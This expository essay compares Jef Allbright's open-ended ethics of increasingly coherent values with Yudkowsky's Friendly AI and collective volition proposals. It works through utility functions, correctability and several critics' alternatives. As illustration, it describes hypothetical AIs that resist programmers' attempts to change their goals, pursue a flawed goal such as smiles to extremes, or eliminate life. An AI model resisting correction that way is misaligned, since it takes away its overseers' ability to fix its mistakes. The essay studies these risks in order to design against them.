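# Jef Allbright's ethics of increasingly coherent values and its dispute with Friendly AI

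## What Friendly AI proposed to fix in advance

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for an artificial intelligence designed so that its goals benefit humanity and continue to do so as the AI improves itself. Yudkowsky worked on the idea in the early 2000s at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and argued for it on two mailing lists, Extropians and SL4. Jef Allbright took part in both lists in the 2000s and later in LessWrong, a discussion site that drew on the same circle. Allbright held that morality is an open-ended process in which groups promote increasingly coherent values. This view conflicts with deciding before launch what a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, will ultimately serve. The dispute is over that AI's criterion, meaning whatever it ultimately uses to rank outcomes or actions, whether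 a list of values or a procedure for finding them.

The Extropy Institute launched the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s for followers of extropianism, a philosophy that looks to science and technology to keep improving the human condition. Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Eric Drexler, Marvin Minsky and Wei Dai all belonged to it, according to a Wikipedia passage quoted in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a LessWrong post. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, listed "intricate and anarchocapitalistic ethics" among its favourite topics. SL4 split off to discuss "Shock Level 4" ideas, the most startling grade of future technology. A participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that SL4 mainly discussed artificial general intelligence and whether it would be dangerous by default. SL4 had moderators, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on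 Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one. A fellow subscriber told Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, that Extropians once admitted only paying members and that nobody archived its early days. Wei Dai hosts a copy of later posts, and a browsable version now holds about 256,000 messages from Extropians and its successor list, extropy-chat. SL4's posts survive in mirrors of its web archive.

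### Why the starting goals matter so much

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. An agent with such a function considers each action open to it, multiplies the number of every possible outcome by the probability that the action leads there, and adds up the products:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over the outcomes, *P* is the probability and *U* is the utility function. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

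The formula includes no test of whether *U* is a good function to have. If the agent can rewrite itself, a change to *U* is one more possible action, and the agent scores it with its current *U*. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, illustrates this with an AI that has three goals, whose programmers want to delete the third. If the AI lets them, its future self will work for only two of its current goals, and the third will go unmet. The AI therefore stops them, so that all three are met. This follows from the calculation alone and requires no pride or survival instinct. Yudkowsky mentions one of the exceptions, which is that an AI might rationally change its goals if the alternative were its own destruction. But the general tendency is strong enough to make a mistake in the first goals very hard to undo.

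People do make such mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines an AI trained to make humans smile, which covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Programmers would notice and patch such a fault in an ordinary program, but this AI is more capable than they are and judges the patch by its faulty goal.

The 2004 essay rejects leaving the goals to develop on their own as a way to avoid the problem. Its list of easy ways to wipe out the human species includes building a self-modifying system that holds no target constant, with directed evolution as the example. The essay gives no argument for this entry, but the reasoning is easy to supply. A powerful process with no stable target could end up almost anywhere, and few of those outcomes would be livable for humans.

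### Goals that the AI itself can doubt

An AI that defends its goals will defend them even if they are wrong. Yudkowsky saw this early, and *Creating Friendly AI* is largely an attempt to design an AI that avoids this problem.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to treat its highest goals the way an agent treats its intermediate ones. Someone who takes a road because it leads to the station will drop the road on learning that it leads elsewhere, and will welcome the information. Similarly, the description of Friendliness in the AI's memory would be a hypothesis about something outside the AI. Editing that description would not change what Friendliness is, just as editing the AI's description of the sky would not change the sky. He called this "external reference semantics".

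Two numerical examples show why such an AI would accept correction. In the first, a plan has a 90% chance of satisfying the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, so the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly (0.9 × 0.9). The AI can raise its chances by improving the description. The programmers are its best source of information, so cutting them off would be a loss by the AI's own standards. In the second example, the AI is initially 90% sure that an action is Friendly. It also has estimates of how often programmers approve, object or stay silent when an action is Friendly and when it isn't. If they type that the action is Friendly, its confidence rises to 99.86%. If they type that the action is unFriendly, the AI becomes 99.9% sure that the action is unFriendly. Silence counts as weak consent and raises its confidence that the action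 is Friendly to about 95%.

Yudkowsky did not think that probabilities alone would be enough. If an AI's goals are only proxies for the signal that adjusts them, then the signal is the true goal and the AI will pursue it. The scheme is also circular, since a young AI believes its programmers are reliable because they told it so. He accepted this circularity as "irreducible" and added another layer beneath it. The AI would see its own code as the product of a chain of causes running back to human intentions, and would treat a break in that chain as a mistake, like a typo. The programmers could then correct errors in the architecture as well as in the goals. If they came to regret this layer itself, they could say so, and ideally the AI would replace it.

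The remaining question is whose intentions count. Yudkowsky wanted the AI's philosophy to rest on psychology that nearly all humans share, with nothing carried over from any particular programmer's personality. He hoped that different teams starting from different places would arrive at the same Friendly AI. In 2001 he called his conclusion about the deepest layer "very tentative".

### Collective volition

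By 2004 he had a more definite answer to what the AI should approximate. He proposed that it act on what humanity would want if humanity knew more and had grown further. People on SL4 knew this proposal as collective volition, and it was later called coherent extrapolated volition.

Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Extrapolating a volition means working out such a choice, and it can involve much more than correcting a mistake about what a box contains.

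The people whose volitions the AI extrapolates are all the humans alive at the time, with no extra weight for the programmers. Chimpanzees are not included at the start, though the extrapolated majority could vote to bring them in later. The AI asks what these people would want under four conditions:

- They knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- They thought faster, or better, so that a week's further thought would already be behind them.
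- They were more the people they wished they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, and also wishes to be free of hatred, the AI leaves the killing out of his volition.
- They had grown up farther together. The AI has to model people influencing one another, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

The extrapolation will give clearer results for some questions than for others, and Yudkowsky introduces three rough measures of the difficulty. *Spread* is unpredictability, where the extrapolation gives several likely answers and no way to choose among them. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the answer to the person as they are today. At short distance, Fred would agree as soon as someone explained it. At medium distance, he would first need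 long education and argument. At long distance, he would find his own volition incomprehensible.

In the essay, coherence means strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It depends on strength and clarity as well as numbers, so a firm, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. Yudkowsky expected more agreement than present quarrels suggest, partly because many quarrels rest on errors of fact, and partly because hatreds point in different directions and cancel while goodwill adds up. He offered this as a reason for hope, but the design does not assume it. If humanity's extrapolated volitions did not cohere, the AI was to report that rather than invent an answer.

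The AI should need much more agreement to bring about a specific future than to prevent one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where spread and muddle are too great, a young Friendly AI leaves the question pending and calls a programmer, or suspends itself, or shuts down in an orderly way, instead of guessing.

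In the same essay, Yudkowsky partly withdrew the rules that tie the AI's influence to the degree of agreement. They seemed to him to describe a pleasant world to live in more than a good starting point, and they might make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He meant collective volition to be an "initial dynamic", a first procedure used mainly to determine what procedure humanity would want instead. The answer could be a revised extrapolation, a constitution, or no AI at all. The programmers therefore had to make the first version good enough to answer that question well, which is easier than getting it right forever.

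One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to leave room for moral growth. People not long ago regarded slavery as normal, and he asked which present customs will horrify our descendants, suggesting caged chimpanzees and compulsory schooling. An AI that extrapolates moral growth could predict such a reaction: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." Yudkowsky also wanted people to go on inventing their own philosophies. He thought the AI would harm them by arguing with them or displaying its reasoning, because they might start asking their volitions for answers instead of looking for their own.

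Yudkowsky's most precise account of what the AI should approximate is in *Re: Collective Volition*, a message to SL4 on 12 June 2004. A list member had described collective volition as data that the AI uses to find out what humans want. Yudkowsky (2004) rejected that description. He argued that an AI with the goal of satisfying human utility functions could alter humans until they were easy to satisfy, and that humans do not have utility functions anyway, since their actual choices do not follow the expected-utility formula. In his proposal, the AI instead asks what extrapolated humankind would *decide*, a broader question than what it would want, and treats its own decision-making as an approximation to that decision. The AI is then not a separate agent trying to satisfy humanity's volition from outside. If extrapolated humankind would decide to rewrite the AI's code, the AI rewrites its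 code. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know how to define this formally.

### Three things "fixed goal" can mean

Critics of Friendly AI could call all this a fixed goal, and the phrase covers at least three different proposals.

One kind of fixed goal is a list of values written in by the programmers, which Yudkowsky consistently rejected. In 2004 he argued that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so an AI given ten commandments, even ten good ones that it understood perfectly, would override everything the list left out. It might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. He applied this even to values he cared about, refusing to put a bill of rights into the initial dynamic after conceding that an extrapolated majority of 80% might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He said that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. His safeguard was a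 "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and may switch the project off but may not steer it. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a summary of his positions, Yudkowsky was still complaining about readers who thought he wanted programmers to write their own philosophies into the machine.

It may also mean a fixed procedure for finding values. This describes collective volition at launch, but perhaps not for long afterwards, because the procedure may replace itself with whatever extrapolated humankind prefers. Programmers still have to choose whose minds to extrapolate, which changes count as knowing more or growing up, and how to combine the results. Yudkowsky acknowledged that different choices might lead to different end states, each stable and the best by its own standard. He wrote, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". A commenter on the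 2008 summary made a similar point less kindly, writing that "even very meta loves are loves" and that many people would not want to live under someone else's.

Friendly AI also required a guarantee that self-modification would preserve the criterion by which the AI searches for actions. The 2004 essay already listed this requirement, and the 2008 summary explains it. Yudkowsky wanted techniques strong enough for an AI to change itself a billion times in succession without losing its values. The guarantee would not cover the results of its actions in the world. He feared that, by default, a carelessly built AI would let its values drift while it improved itself, then become clever enough to protect them and freeze whatever values it had by then.

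"Fixed goal" fits this last demand best. A fixed goal is compatible with a procedure that can rewrite itself completely, provided the only rewriting allowed is the kind that extrapolated humankind would choose. An AI that replaced its code on those grounds would still be following its criterion, not drifting from it. Friendly AI therefore leaves the values open and, in principle, the procedure too. Before launch, it fixes the first procedure and the rule that later changes must come through it. Yudkowsky thought the programmers could halt the project at any point before launch, but that they must eventually set the AI "irrevocably in motion" and have no further special say.

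## Allbright's definition of morality, part by part

While Yudkowsky was designing a machine, Allbright was trying to say what people are doing when they call an action moral. Allbright gave the fullest version of this definition in a comment on LessWrong. In a separate comment there, on misleading habits that games teach, Allbright compared games to school. In both, someone has set out levels with right answers, and a player with enough skill converges on them. Outside games and school, nobody gets a list of challenges, and people's situation keeps getting wider and less certain. Allbright's definition of morality likewise describes a direction in which a group can move, with no top level or final answer.

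The definition applies to agents who interact in groups, and in groups of groups. They see an action as moral, or "right-in-principle", when they judge that it promotes "an increasing context of increasingly coherent values" through "instrumental methods increasingly effective, in principle, over increasing scope of consequences".

In September 2008 Allbright asked extropy-chat for a simple term meaning "increasingly coherent over increasing context", because correspondents kept getting lost after about the second "increasingly". In *increasingly coherent over increasing context*, fellow subscriber Corbin (2008) suggested "expanding synthesis over increasing context" and "improved synthesis over wider applicability", but was only 80% certain that these captured the idea. Allbright agreed that examples would help. A few years earlier Allbright had begun a full written account, but found that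 it would have to allow for too many different backgrounds and points of view, and settled for "planting seeds" on the lists.

The wording also varied. Looking back on arguments made on the lists from 2004 to about 2010, Allbright described values as "increasingly coherent over an increasing context of meaning-making". Here the context is the range over which values must be coherent. In the fuller statement, a moral action widens that context. This difference matters once a group starts discarding values.

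### Values, coherence, context, methods and scope

Values are whatever an agent cares about. Allbright called them "hierarchical and fine-grained", which suggests that broad concerns such as safety sit above narrower ones such as a sound roof, and that people have many of the narrower ones. Values lead to preferences, preferences to actions, and actions to consequences. The agent then revises its view of what matters and what works.

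Allbright distinguished values from goals. In *FW: New Paper: Socio-Technological Acceleration* (2007), he recommended a paper by Francis Heylighen, a researcher on evolution and complexity at the Free University of Brussels. One of his few complaints was that Heylighen described agents as acting to achieve goals, when they act to express their values. An agent can reach a goal and stop pursuing it, whereas a parent who values a child's health never finishes caring about it.

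Values are coherent to the degree that a person or group can pursue them together without one defeating another. For example, wanting a quiet life is more coherent with wanting a garden than with wanting a career in politics. A group's values can be coherent even if its members want different things, as long as those things are compatible. In collective volition, by contrast, coherence meant strong agreement among people's extrapolated wishes.

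Context is the range of agents, experience and meaning from which people draw their values and against which they test them. A rule that works well inside one family may fail once the family has neighbours. Allbright thought the phrase about coherence and context applied equally well to the philosophy of science. Newton, for example, explained falling stones and orbiting planets with the same laws. His theory explained more than earlier ones and was more coherent. Allbright thought people's values could grow in a similar way. People would also have to accept an ever-broader idea of "self", and he listed their unwillingness to do so among the reasons his own theory never caught on.

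Methods are the means agents use to promote their values, including tools, institutions and scientific knowledge. The words "in principle" presumably rule out luck. A farmer who plants at random and has a good harvest has not found an effective method. Scope is the range of consequences the agent takes into account, across people, time and kinds of effect. A method that works well over a week may fail over a decade.

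### Two dimensions of growth

Allbright called values and methods "orthogonal", a term from geometry for directions at right angles, where moving along one involves no movement along the other. Suppose a government predicts a dam's effects over the next century, including the flooding of an inhabited valley, but doesn't care about the people who live there. Its methods have a wide scope, but its values come from a narrow context. If a religious community cares about every living creature but treats the sick with useless remedies, its values have a wide context but its methods are poor.

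The dam example also shows the difference between context and scope, which are easy to confuse because widening either one means considering more. Scope is the range of effects that the government foresees and plans for, while context is the people and experience that shape what it wants. The government can know exactly what will happen to the valley and still give the people who live there no say in what counts as a good result.

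Allbright thought that most people accept growth in methods, because they have seen science and technology advance, but find growth in values harder to accept.

Growth in both dimensions comes from repeated trial. People act on their present values with their present methods, and the consequences select for the values and methods that "work", by which Allbright meant "persist". People then use these in the next trial. Allbright expected setbacks, and usually described the pattern as two steps forward and one step back.

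On Allbright's account, this process favours cooperation because people can produce more together than separately. Ancestors who took advantage of such gains tended to survive, and so did their habits of choice. Their descendants feel that such choices are moral. Over many rounds, selection tends toward outcomes that are lasting and "positive-sum", meaning the participants gain more in total than they lose.

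Heylighen's paper supplies part of the mechanism. He presents evolution as trial and error that accumulates knowledge. Better technology brings agents into contact more often, creating more opportunities for conflict, but evolution also produces institutions that reduce the friction. Allbright wrote that adding some evolutionary psychology to this, and clearing up some problems about the nature of subjective agents, would lead to "my Arrow of Morality theory".

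### An invented example: two villages and a lake

Two villages share a lake that can sustain a catch of 100 tonnes of fish a year. If each village takes 80 tonnes, the stock is gone in three years. If each takes 50 tonnes, they can keep fishing indefinitely. The table gives the two villages' combined catch in tonnes.

| Years of fishing | 80 tonnes each | 50 tonnes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 100 |
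| 3 | 480 | 300 |
| 4 | 480 | 400 |
| 5 | 480 | 500 |
| 10 | 480 | 1,000 |

The better policy depends on the scope of the consequences the villagers consider. Heavy fishing yields more over four years or less, but restraint yields more from the fifth year on. A villager who starts to look ten years ahead instead of three can therefore change sides without changing values. Scope can also widen to include more people, as when the villagers consider the other village's catch, or other creatures, such as the birds that feed on the lake.

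Knowing this is not enough to save the fish. If one village limits itself to 50 tonnes a year while the other keeps taking 80, the total is still 130 tonnes, more than the lake can sustain. The villages need a better method. Larger nets are very effective at raising this year's catch, but a joint quota, with everyone weighing their fish at the same jetty, stays effective for much longer.

The quota also makes the villagers' values more coherent. Under heavy fishing, their wish to eat as much as possible now defeats their wish to leave their children a living, and each village's fishing undermines the other's. With the quota, both villages can eat and expect to go on fishing. Their context has also widened, since the elders of each village now hear what the other has learned from bad years and what it hopes to keep. Anyone who holds a value such as "our village should always have the biggest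 catch" has to defend it to the people who would lose by it.

The quota is better by every part of Allbright's definition, which makes the example easy. Real choices often improve one thing but make another worse.

### Neither objective nor arbitrary

In Allbright's sense, "moral" does not apply to an agent that is alone and expects to remain so. Such an agent can only call things "good" relative to its present values. A castaway who eats all the fish in a pond may regret it when hunger comes, but has wronged nobody. If the castaway expects a ship to bring other people, whether to eat all the fish becomes a moral question. The definition does not settle who counts as an agent with whom the castaway interacts, so it is less clear what Allbright would say about a castaway who torments a seabird.

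Allbright holds that an action is "better" only from some perspective, and "right" only from a larger one. People feel that their shared values are objective because they have a common evolutionary history and live in the same physical world, so they mostly meet others who share those values. There is no "god-like point of view" from which the values could be objective. Allbright had told the Extropians list in November 2002 that moral questions always arise within human values.

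But Allbright thought there are limits to what people can value, because their knowledge of values and methods has come from testing, with great losses, in an environment they share. Similarly, particular people in particular forests learned which mushrooms are edible, often painfully, and no one can make a poisonous mushroom edible by choosing to believe that it is.

Allbright reasons that no moral view can be objective because agents' knowledge of their values and methods has no ultimate grounding. But limits on what people can know about a subject do not show that the subject itself depends on their point of view. People's knowledge of mushrooms has no ultimate grounding either, and a poisonous mushroom is still poisonous whatever anyone thinks. Allbright would probably have resisted the comparison, having thought since childhood that even entropy and probability mean nothing without reference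 to an observer. This position is consistent, but the argument about morality works only if the reader already accepts a general view about knowledge and reality.

### The tree and the arrow

Allbright often compared agents to leaves at the tips of a growing tree whose trunk is rooted in the physics of the world. Each leaf explores the "adjacent possible", meaning options just beyond those it already has. People who disagree can trace their values back from the tips toward the trunk until they reach a branch that supports them all. Branches nearer the trunk are thicker and "increasingly probable", presumably because values that arise from widespread conditions of life are shared by more agents.

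In the lake example, one village fishes with nets and the other with lines, and each thinks the other's method is disgraceful. Closer to the trunk, both want to make a fair living from the lake, and closer still, both want to stay alive. The villages can recognise these shared aims without changing how they fish.

Allbright wrote that agents "must find agreement" when they reach the common branch. This seems too strong, because people can share a value and still fight over who gets to satisfy it. Both villages want fish, which is why they are in conflict. Tracing their values back to a common branch gives them something to bargain about, but they still need a method, such as the quota, to reach an agreement they can keep.

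The "Arrow of Morality" has no particular destination. Allbright said it points outward from the trunk, "with increasing coherence over increasing context". The two images are consistent if people go inward to find what they already share and outward to learn what else they could value and do. A group that only went inward would end up with a few values that everyone already held, such as staying alive.

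Allbright therefore advised people to become more aware of their evolving values and of how well their methods promote them. Allbright also argued that they need a framework for making decisions too complex for any individual. In 2002 Allbright had already recommended finding ways to improve empathy, understanding and communication, but the later advice puts more emphasis on how groups make decisions. The villages, for example, might keep a shared record of catches, model how the fish stock responds, and meet regularly to discuss what people want from the lake. These tools would help the villagers notice sooner when their values conflict or their methods fail, without deciding which values they should have.

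### Pairs that the definition cannot rank

Allbright gave no scale for any part of the definition. In the 2008 request to extropy-chat, Allbright described the ideas as "better expressed mathematically" but supplied no mathematics. A simple version is possible, however. Give each option a score for the coherence of the values it promotes (*k*), their context (*c*), the effectiveness of its methods (*e*) and the scope of consequences (*s*). Then option A is better than option B if

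k(A) ≥ k(B), c(A) ≥ c(B), e(A) ≥ e(B) and s(A) ≥ s(B),

with A strictly ahead on at least one of the four. The quota beats heavy fishing by this test.

Now suppose a third village asks to join. Its people consider fishing in the spawning season a sin, and they want everyone else to stop. Admitting them would widen the agreement's context by bringing in more people and more experience, but it would make the villagers' values less coherent. The definition does not determine whether admitting them is better, because it has no rule for how much coherence is worth giving up for a given gain in context.

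Such cases could be very common. If the four scores were independent and had no ties, A would beat B on all four in one case out of 16, and B would beat A on all four in another, so the definition would rank only one pair in eight. The real proportion may well be higher, since Allbright thought that growth in values and methods tend to reinforce each other. Villages that trust one another can run better quotas, and successful quotas build trust. But this is a tendency over time, and the villagers can't use it to decide how to answer the third village's request today.

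Letting people assess each step with the values they have at the time creates another difficulty. If the standard stayed the same, a series of improvements would always end better than it started. But if the villagers' idea of coherence or effectiveness changes at every step, each generation may approve of its own step and the founders might still be horrified by the result.

An incomplete ranking may be acceptable in a theory about direction. People often cannot say which of two good things is morally better, and a theory that always produced an answer might imply more precision than anyone has. A community can also argue, try one option and go back. An incomplete ranking matters more for an agent that has to act immediately or cannot reverse its choice. A utility function avoids this problem by giving every outcome a number, though someone still has to choose the numbers.

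### Becoming coherent by caring about less

An easy way to make values more coherent is to have fewer of them. A villager who cares only about eating today has no conflict between today's meal and the children's future, so the villager's values are perfectly coherent, and heavy fishing serves them well.

Allbright's best protection against this is his requirement that context increase. In the fuller LessWrong statement, a moral action promotes a wider context as well as greater coherence. A village that stops caring about its children becomes more coherent, but it now draws its values from a narrower range of experience and meaning, so the change is at least not an improvement under his definition.

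The version about coherence "over an increasing context" is more open to counterexamples. Suppose one village conquers its neighbours and makes them all live by a single value, obedience. That value now applies to more people in more situations, and very little conflicts with it. Allbright could reply that the context is one of "meaning-making", so it has to include the conquered people's own ways of finding meaning. Values are also supposed to be fine-grained, and a world with only obedience has lost nearly all its detail. This is a reasonable reading of the definition, but it depends on measuring context by the variety of values that people keep, and Allbright never said how to measure context.

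Even on that reading, a group may drop one value while gaining others. Suppose the two villages hold a spring feast that requires a large catch in the spawning season, and the third village will join the agreement if they abolish it. The agreement would then include more people, bring in new traditions and have fewer conflicts. Under the definition, the whole change may well count as moral progress, even though the feast is lost.

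A rule against ever discarding values would be no better. One village may have a long-standing wish to see the other humiliated, and the agreement will work better if that wish dies out. The feast and the grudge both interfere with what other people want, so a test of coherence counts against both, although most people would regret losing the feast and not the grudge. Allbright could say that the villagers should decide by their present values, after hearing from everyone the choice affects. That would protect the feast as long as enough of them cared about it, but a generation that grew up without it would have no such reason to bring it back.

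## Should the criterion be settled before the AI is built?

In the autumn of 2004, Allbright applied this open-ended view of morality to collective volition in a thread on SL4. The thread shared its title with *The Future of Human Evolution*, an essay the philosopher Nick Bostrom had just finished. The documented reply to Allbright came from Michael Wilson, not Yudkowsky. Wilson, a list member who counted himself among the "implementers" of AI, answered several people at once on 1 October. In *Re: The Future of Human Evolution* (Wilson, 2004), he quoted two passages from Allbright, whose name he spelled "Jeff Albright", and replied to both.

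In the first passage, Allbright wrote that moral choices can "influence the direction, but not the destination of our path". People influence the direction by becoming more aware of themselves, their environment and the principles of growth. But the path is open-ended, and so "not something amenable to extrapolation and control". Allbright was friendlier to Yudkowsky in the second passage. He expected the next step to involve growing awareness of humanity's "multi-vectored" collective volition, presumably meaning wishes that pull in many directions. He wanted people to use that awareness to find principles that work, while heading for "an inherently unknowable future".

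Wilson called the advice "a meaningless generalism" and the conclusion "simply wrong". He argued that nobody knows how far extrapolation is possible, but that it depends on simplifying assumptions, which a superintelligence could make true. For example, it could make the future much easier to predict by eliminating all sentient life, a form of control that Wilson wanted to avoid.

The example weakens Allbright's claim about destinations. Extinction is a destination, and people can choose it or reach it by mistake. Anyone who influences a path's direction also influences where it can lead. It is more plausible to claim only that people cannot pick out a good future in detail and steer to it. Yudkowsky's proposal already allowed for this, since it required much more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one.

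Wilson concluded that the people likely to influence humanity's fate must first create a "consensus preference function for possible futures", a shared ranking of possible outcomes, and then find a workable way to verify their choices. He rejected launching a superintelligence just to see what happens. He also argued that people who want to steer away from extinction must decide where to steer instead. That doesn't quite follow, because people can avoid a danger without choosing a destination, but a superintelligence that keeps acting after the danger has passed does need some basis for deciding what to do.

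Wilson sided with Allbright on one point. Yudkowsky wanted the programmers, for ethical reasons, to treat the extrapolation as a black box and not meddle with it. Wilson thought this probably wouldn't work. He expected the AI to need many trial runs and a lot of feedback, so the programmers would inevitably glimpse some of the possible futures.

Replying to someone else, Wilson raised another worry about collective volition, which uses a wiser version of a person to advise the present one. If the person loses something important while becoming wiser, the present person cannot recognise the loss and the wiser one doesn't report it. Wilson suggested that the AI running the process should act as a neutral party and look for such losses, though this would make it harder to keep the simulated people's awareness of being simulated from affecting the result. The two villages' spring feast could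 disappear in the same way, so Yudkowsky's procedure and Allbright's definition share this weakness.

### How much of moral growth is predictable

Yudkowsky had tried to make room for moral growth, so Allbright may seem to be attacking a plan nobody proposed. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave the options open and wait where humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made. He thought it unlikely that a grand unifying theory of morality existed, and expected people to reach the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". He also expected direct voting to take over once people were wise enough for their votes to match their volitions. Allbright could have agreed with much of this.

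His doubt about extrapolation is harder to answer. In Allbright's account, values grow by trial, so an AI that predicts people's future values has to work out the results of trials that nobody has run. It could simulate people in full detail, but then the simulated people would go through the growth and its setbacks in place of the real ones. Collective volition was supposed to avoid this, and Wilson (2005), in *Re: Extrapolated volition*, listed a rule against creating sentient beings during the extrapolation as one of the few basic rules that the proposal kept. The AI therefore has to predict the lessons of experience without anyone having the experience. It is easy enough to predict that a smoker will come to regret smoking, but much harder to predict what people will learn from growing up among technologies and arguments that don't exist yet.

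The strength of Allbright's objection depends on how much of moral growth is unpredictable, and collective volition includes a way to find out. If nearly all of it is, the extrapolation will show too much spread, Yudkowsky's term for unpredictability, and the AI will stop. If only half is, the AI can act on the rest. This safeguard works only if the AI measures its own uncertainty correctly. Wilson's remark about simplifying assumptions suggests one way it could fail. An AI with power over people's lives can make its predictions come true by narrowing their options, which would lower the spread even if the AI understood people no better.

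Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher developing a system called Novamente, raised a different difficulty. Superhumanly intelligent minds might tend to settle into one of a few stable outlooks, with a person's surroundings determining which one. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, Goertzel (2005) was not at all comfortable with choosing the outlook that most people would reach, averaged over every plausible environment. If 40% of extrapolated lives ended in one outlook, 35% in a second and 25% in a third, the most common outlook might change when the programmers changed their minds about which environments were plausible. Yudkowsky could reply that spread measures such a split, so the AI should hesitate, but the programmers would still have chosen the environments and decided how much disagreement is too much.

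Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made the complaint closest to Allbright's. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) accused the Singularity Institute of envisioning a "final" state of the human future. He argued that all of history suggests a process with no final end, and that a theory of friendliness should not rely on there being one. He also doubted that the extrapolation would converge, since any prediction gives a range of possible futures and there may be no single volition that fits them all.

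The charge about a final state is only partly fair. Yudkowsky meant his procedure to be only the first one. Even if it rewrote itself into a version that it would keep, only the method would be final, and people could go on changing. But the AI has to stop extrapolating somewhere to act, and people then live under rules drawn from a predicted later stage of their own growth.

Yudkowsky worried about the reverse case. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800, when even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and asked whether the past should have a veto over the future. Allbright could have asked why a predicted future should have a veto over people who have not yet lived through the changes leading to it. Yudkowsky would probably have answered that the AI would be sparing them later regret. That is a good answer if the prediction is reliable,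 which is the point in dispute.

### What a programmer could build

Wilson's complaint that Allbright's advice was too general is strongest when the person taking the advice has to write a program. In his 2005 message, Wilson distinguished five ways to design the goals of a Friendly AI:

| Approach | What programmers settle first | What happens to the goals later |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable rules | Rules meant to shape the rest of history | They stay as they are |
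| Ground rules with metagoals | First goals, plus goals for revising them | The AI revises them as it thinks and interacts with the world |
| Ground rules with human control | First goals, plus a rule for who may change them | People change them, for example by a majority vote of the United Nations |
| Minimal specification | A method for deriving goals from a source such as human brains | The AI derives them before it affects the world |
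| A single task | One job and a limit on how long the AI runs | The AI shuts down |

Wilson thought the first approach was generally a bad idea and called the United Nations example a "failure scenario". He put *Creating Friendly AI* in the second group and collective volition almost in the fourth. He added that the results of collective volition would depend on its starting conditions far more than Yudkowsky might like.

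Allbright's view fits the second approach best, because in that approach the goals change through contact with the world. But a programmer would still have to write the rule for revising them, since an AI needs some way to rank its actions and a general attitude of openness does not provide one. "Promote increasingly coherent values over an increasing context" could serve as that rule only if someone supplied the missing measures of coherence and context, and a way to weigh one against the other. The resulting formula would then be the AI's criterion, and the AI would have the usual reasons to protect it.

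Allbright could reply that he was advising people and didn't want to design such a machine. His wish for tools to help groups decide does give programmers some guidance, which is to build aids to judgment rather than an AI that rules. But it doesn't stop other programmers from building such an AI anyway. Hibbard saw a similar gap in collective volition. If Yudkowsky's AI found no coherent volition and shut itself down, other groups could still create a superintelligence by other methods.

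This gap is most serious if nobody can correct the first powerful AI. Allbright expected progress to take two steps forward and one step back, but that requires people to survive their mistakes. Suppose each new AI system has a 5% chance of making a disastrous mistake. If people can recover from such mistakes, they will face one on average over twenty systems and learn from it. If they can't, their chance of getting through all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

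The same reasoning counts against a criterion that programmers settle in advance and cannot revise, because that is also a trial, and it allows only one attempt. The attempt is worth making if careful thought beforehand can make a mistake unlikely enough. If moral growth is as unpredictable as Allbright believed, such thought may not help much. Both sides therefore have reason to want a first AI that people can still correct, which Yudkowsky had tried to design in 2001. By 2004 his general rule was to trust nothing "until you see that it works better than you do". But some faults may appear only after the AI has the power to prevent their repair.

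Waiting for a perfect theory is also risky. Wilson said in 2005 that he would rather see humanity reach the future with a few problems than have an unfriendly AI destroy the world while Friendly AI's designers pursued perfection.

### Goertzel's and Hibbard's alternatives

Goertzel (2004) proposed his own goal in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, a few months before Yudkowsky published collective volition. He wanted a principle general enough to apply after minds and technology had changed beyond recognition. He began with maximising happiness, but feared that this might produce a universe of pure pleasure with no life or intelligence in it. He therefore added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Maximising happiness and growth might still favour replacing humans, who are far from maximally happy, so he added choice. He called the goal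 of maximising all three "Voluntary Joyous Growth".

This goal includes growth, as Allbright's does, but an AI could use it to rank any two futures, given scores for happiness (*H*), growth (*G*) and choice (*C*) and a weight *w* for each:

V = w₁H + w₂G + w₃C

Suppose one future scores 9 for happiness, 9 for growth and 2 for choice, while another scores 6, 6 and 9. With equal weights, the second future wins by 21 to 20. If happiness counts double, the first wins by 29 to 27, and people lose most of their say over their lives. Goertzel accepted that the three aims would conflict and need weighting, and that choice was not absolute. When two beings' wills clash, the AI sides with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth.

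Goertzel was more careful than Allbright about whether people can affect the post-human future. He listed three possibilities: present choices may lead to very different post-human worlds, all choices may lead to the same one, or humans may join a realm that other minds already occupy. He had no idea how likely each was. A programmer has reason to worry about the choice of criterion only in the first case. Allbright's claim, taken literally, suggests one of the other two, but calling the future unknowable gives no reason to think that all choices lead to the same world.

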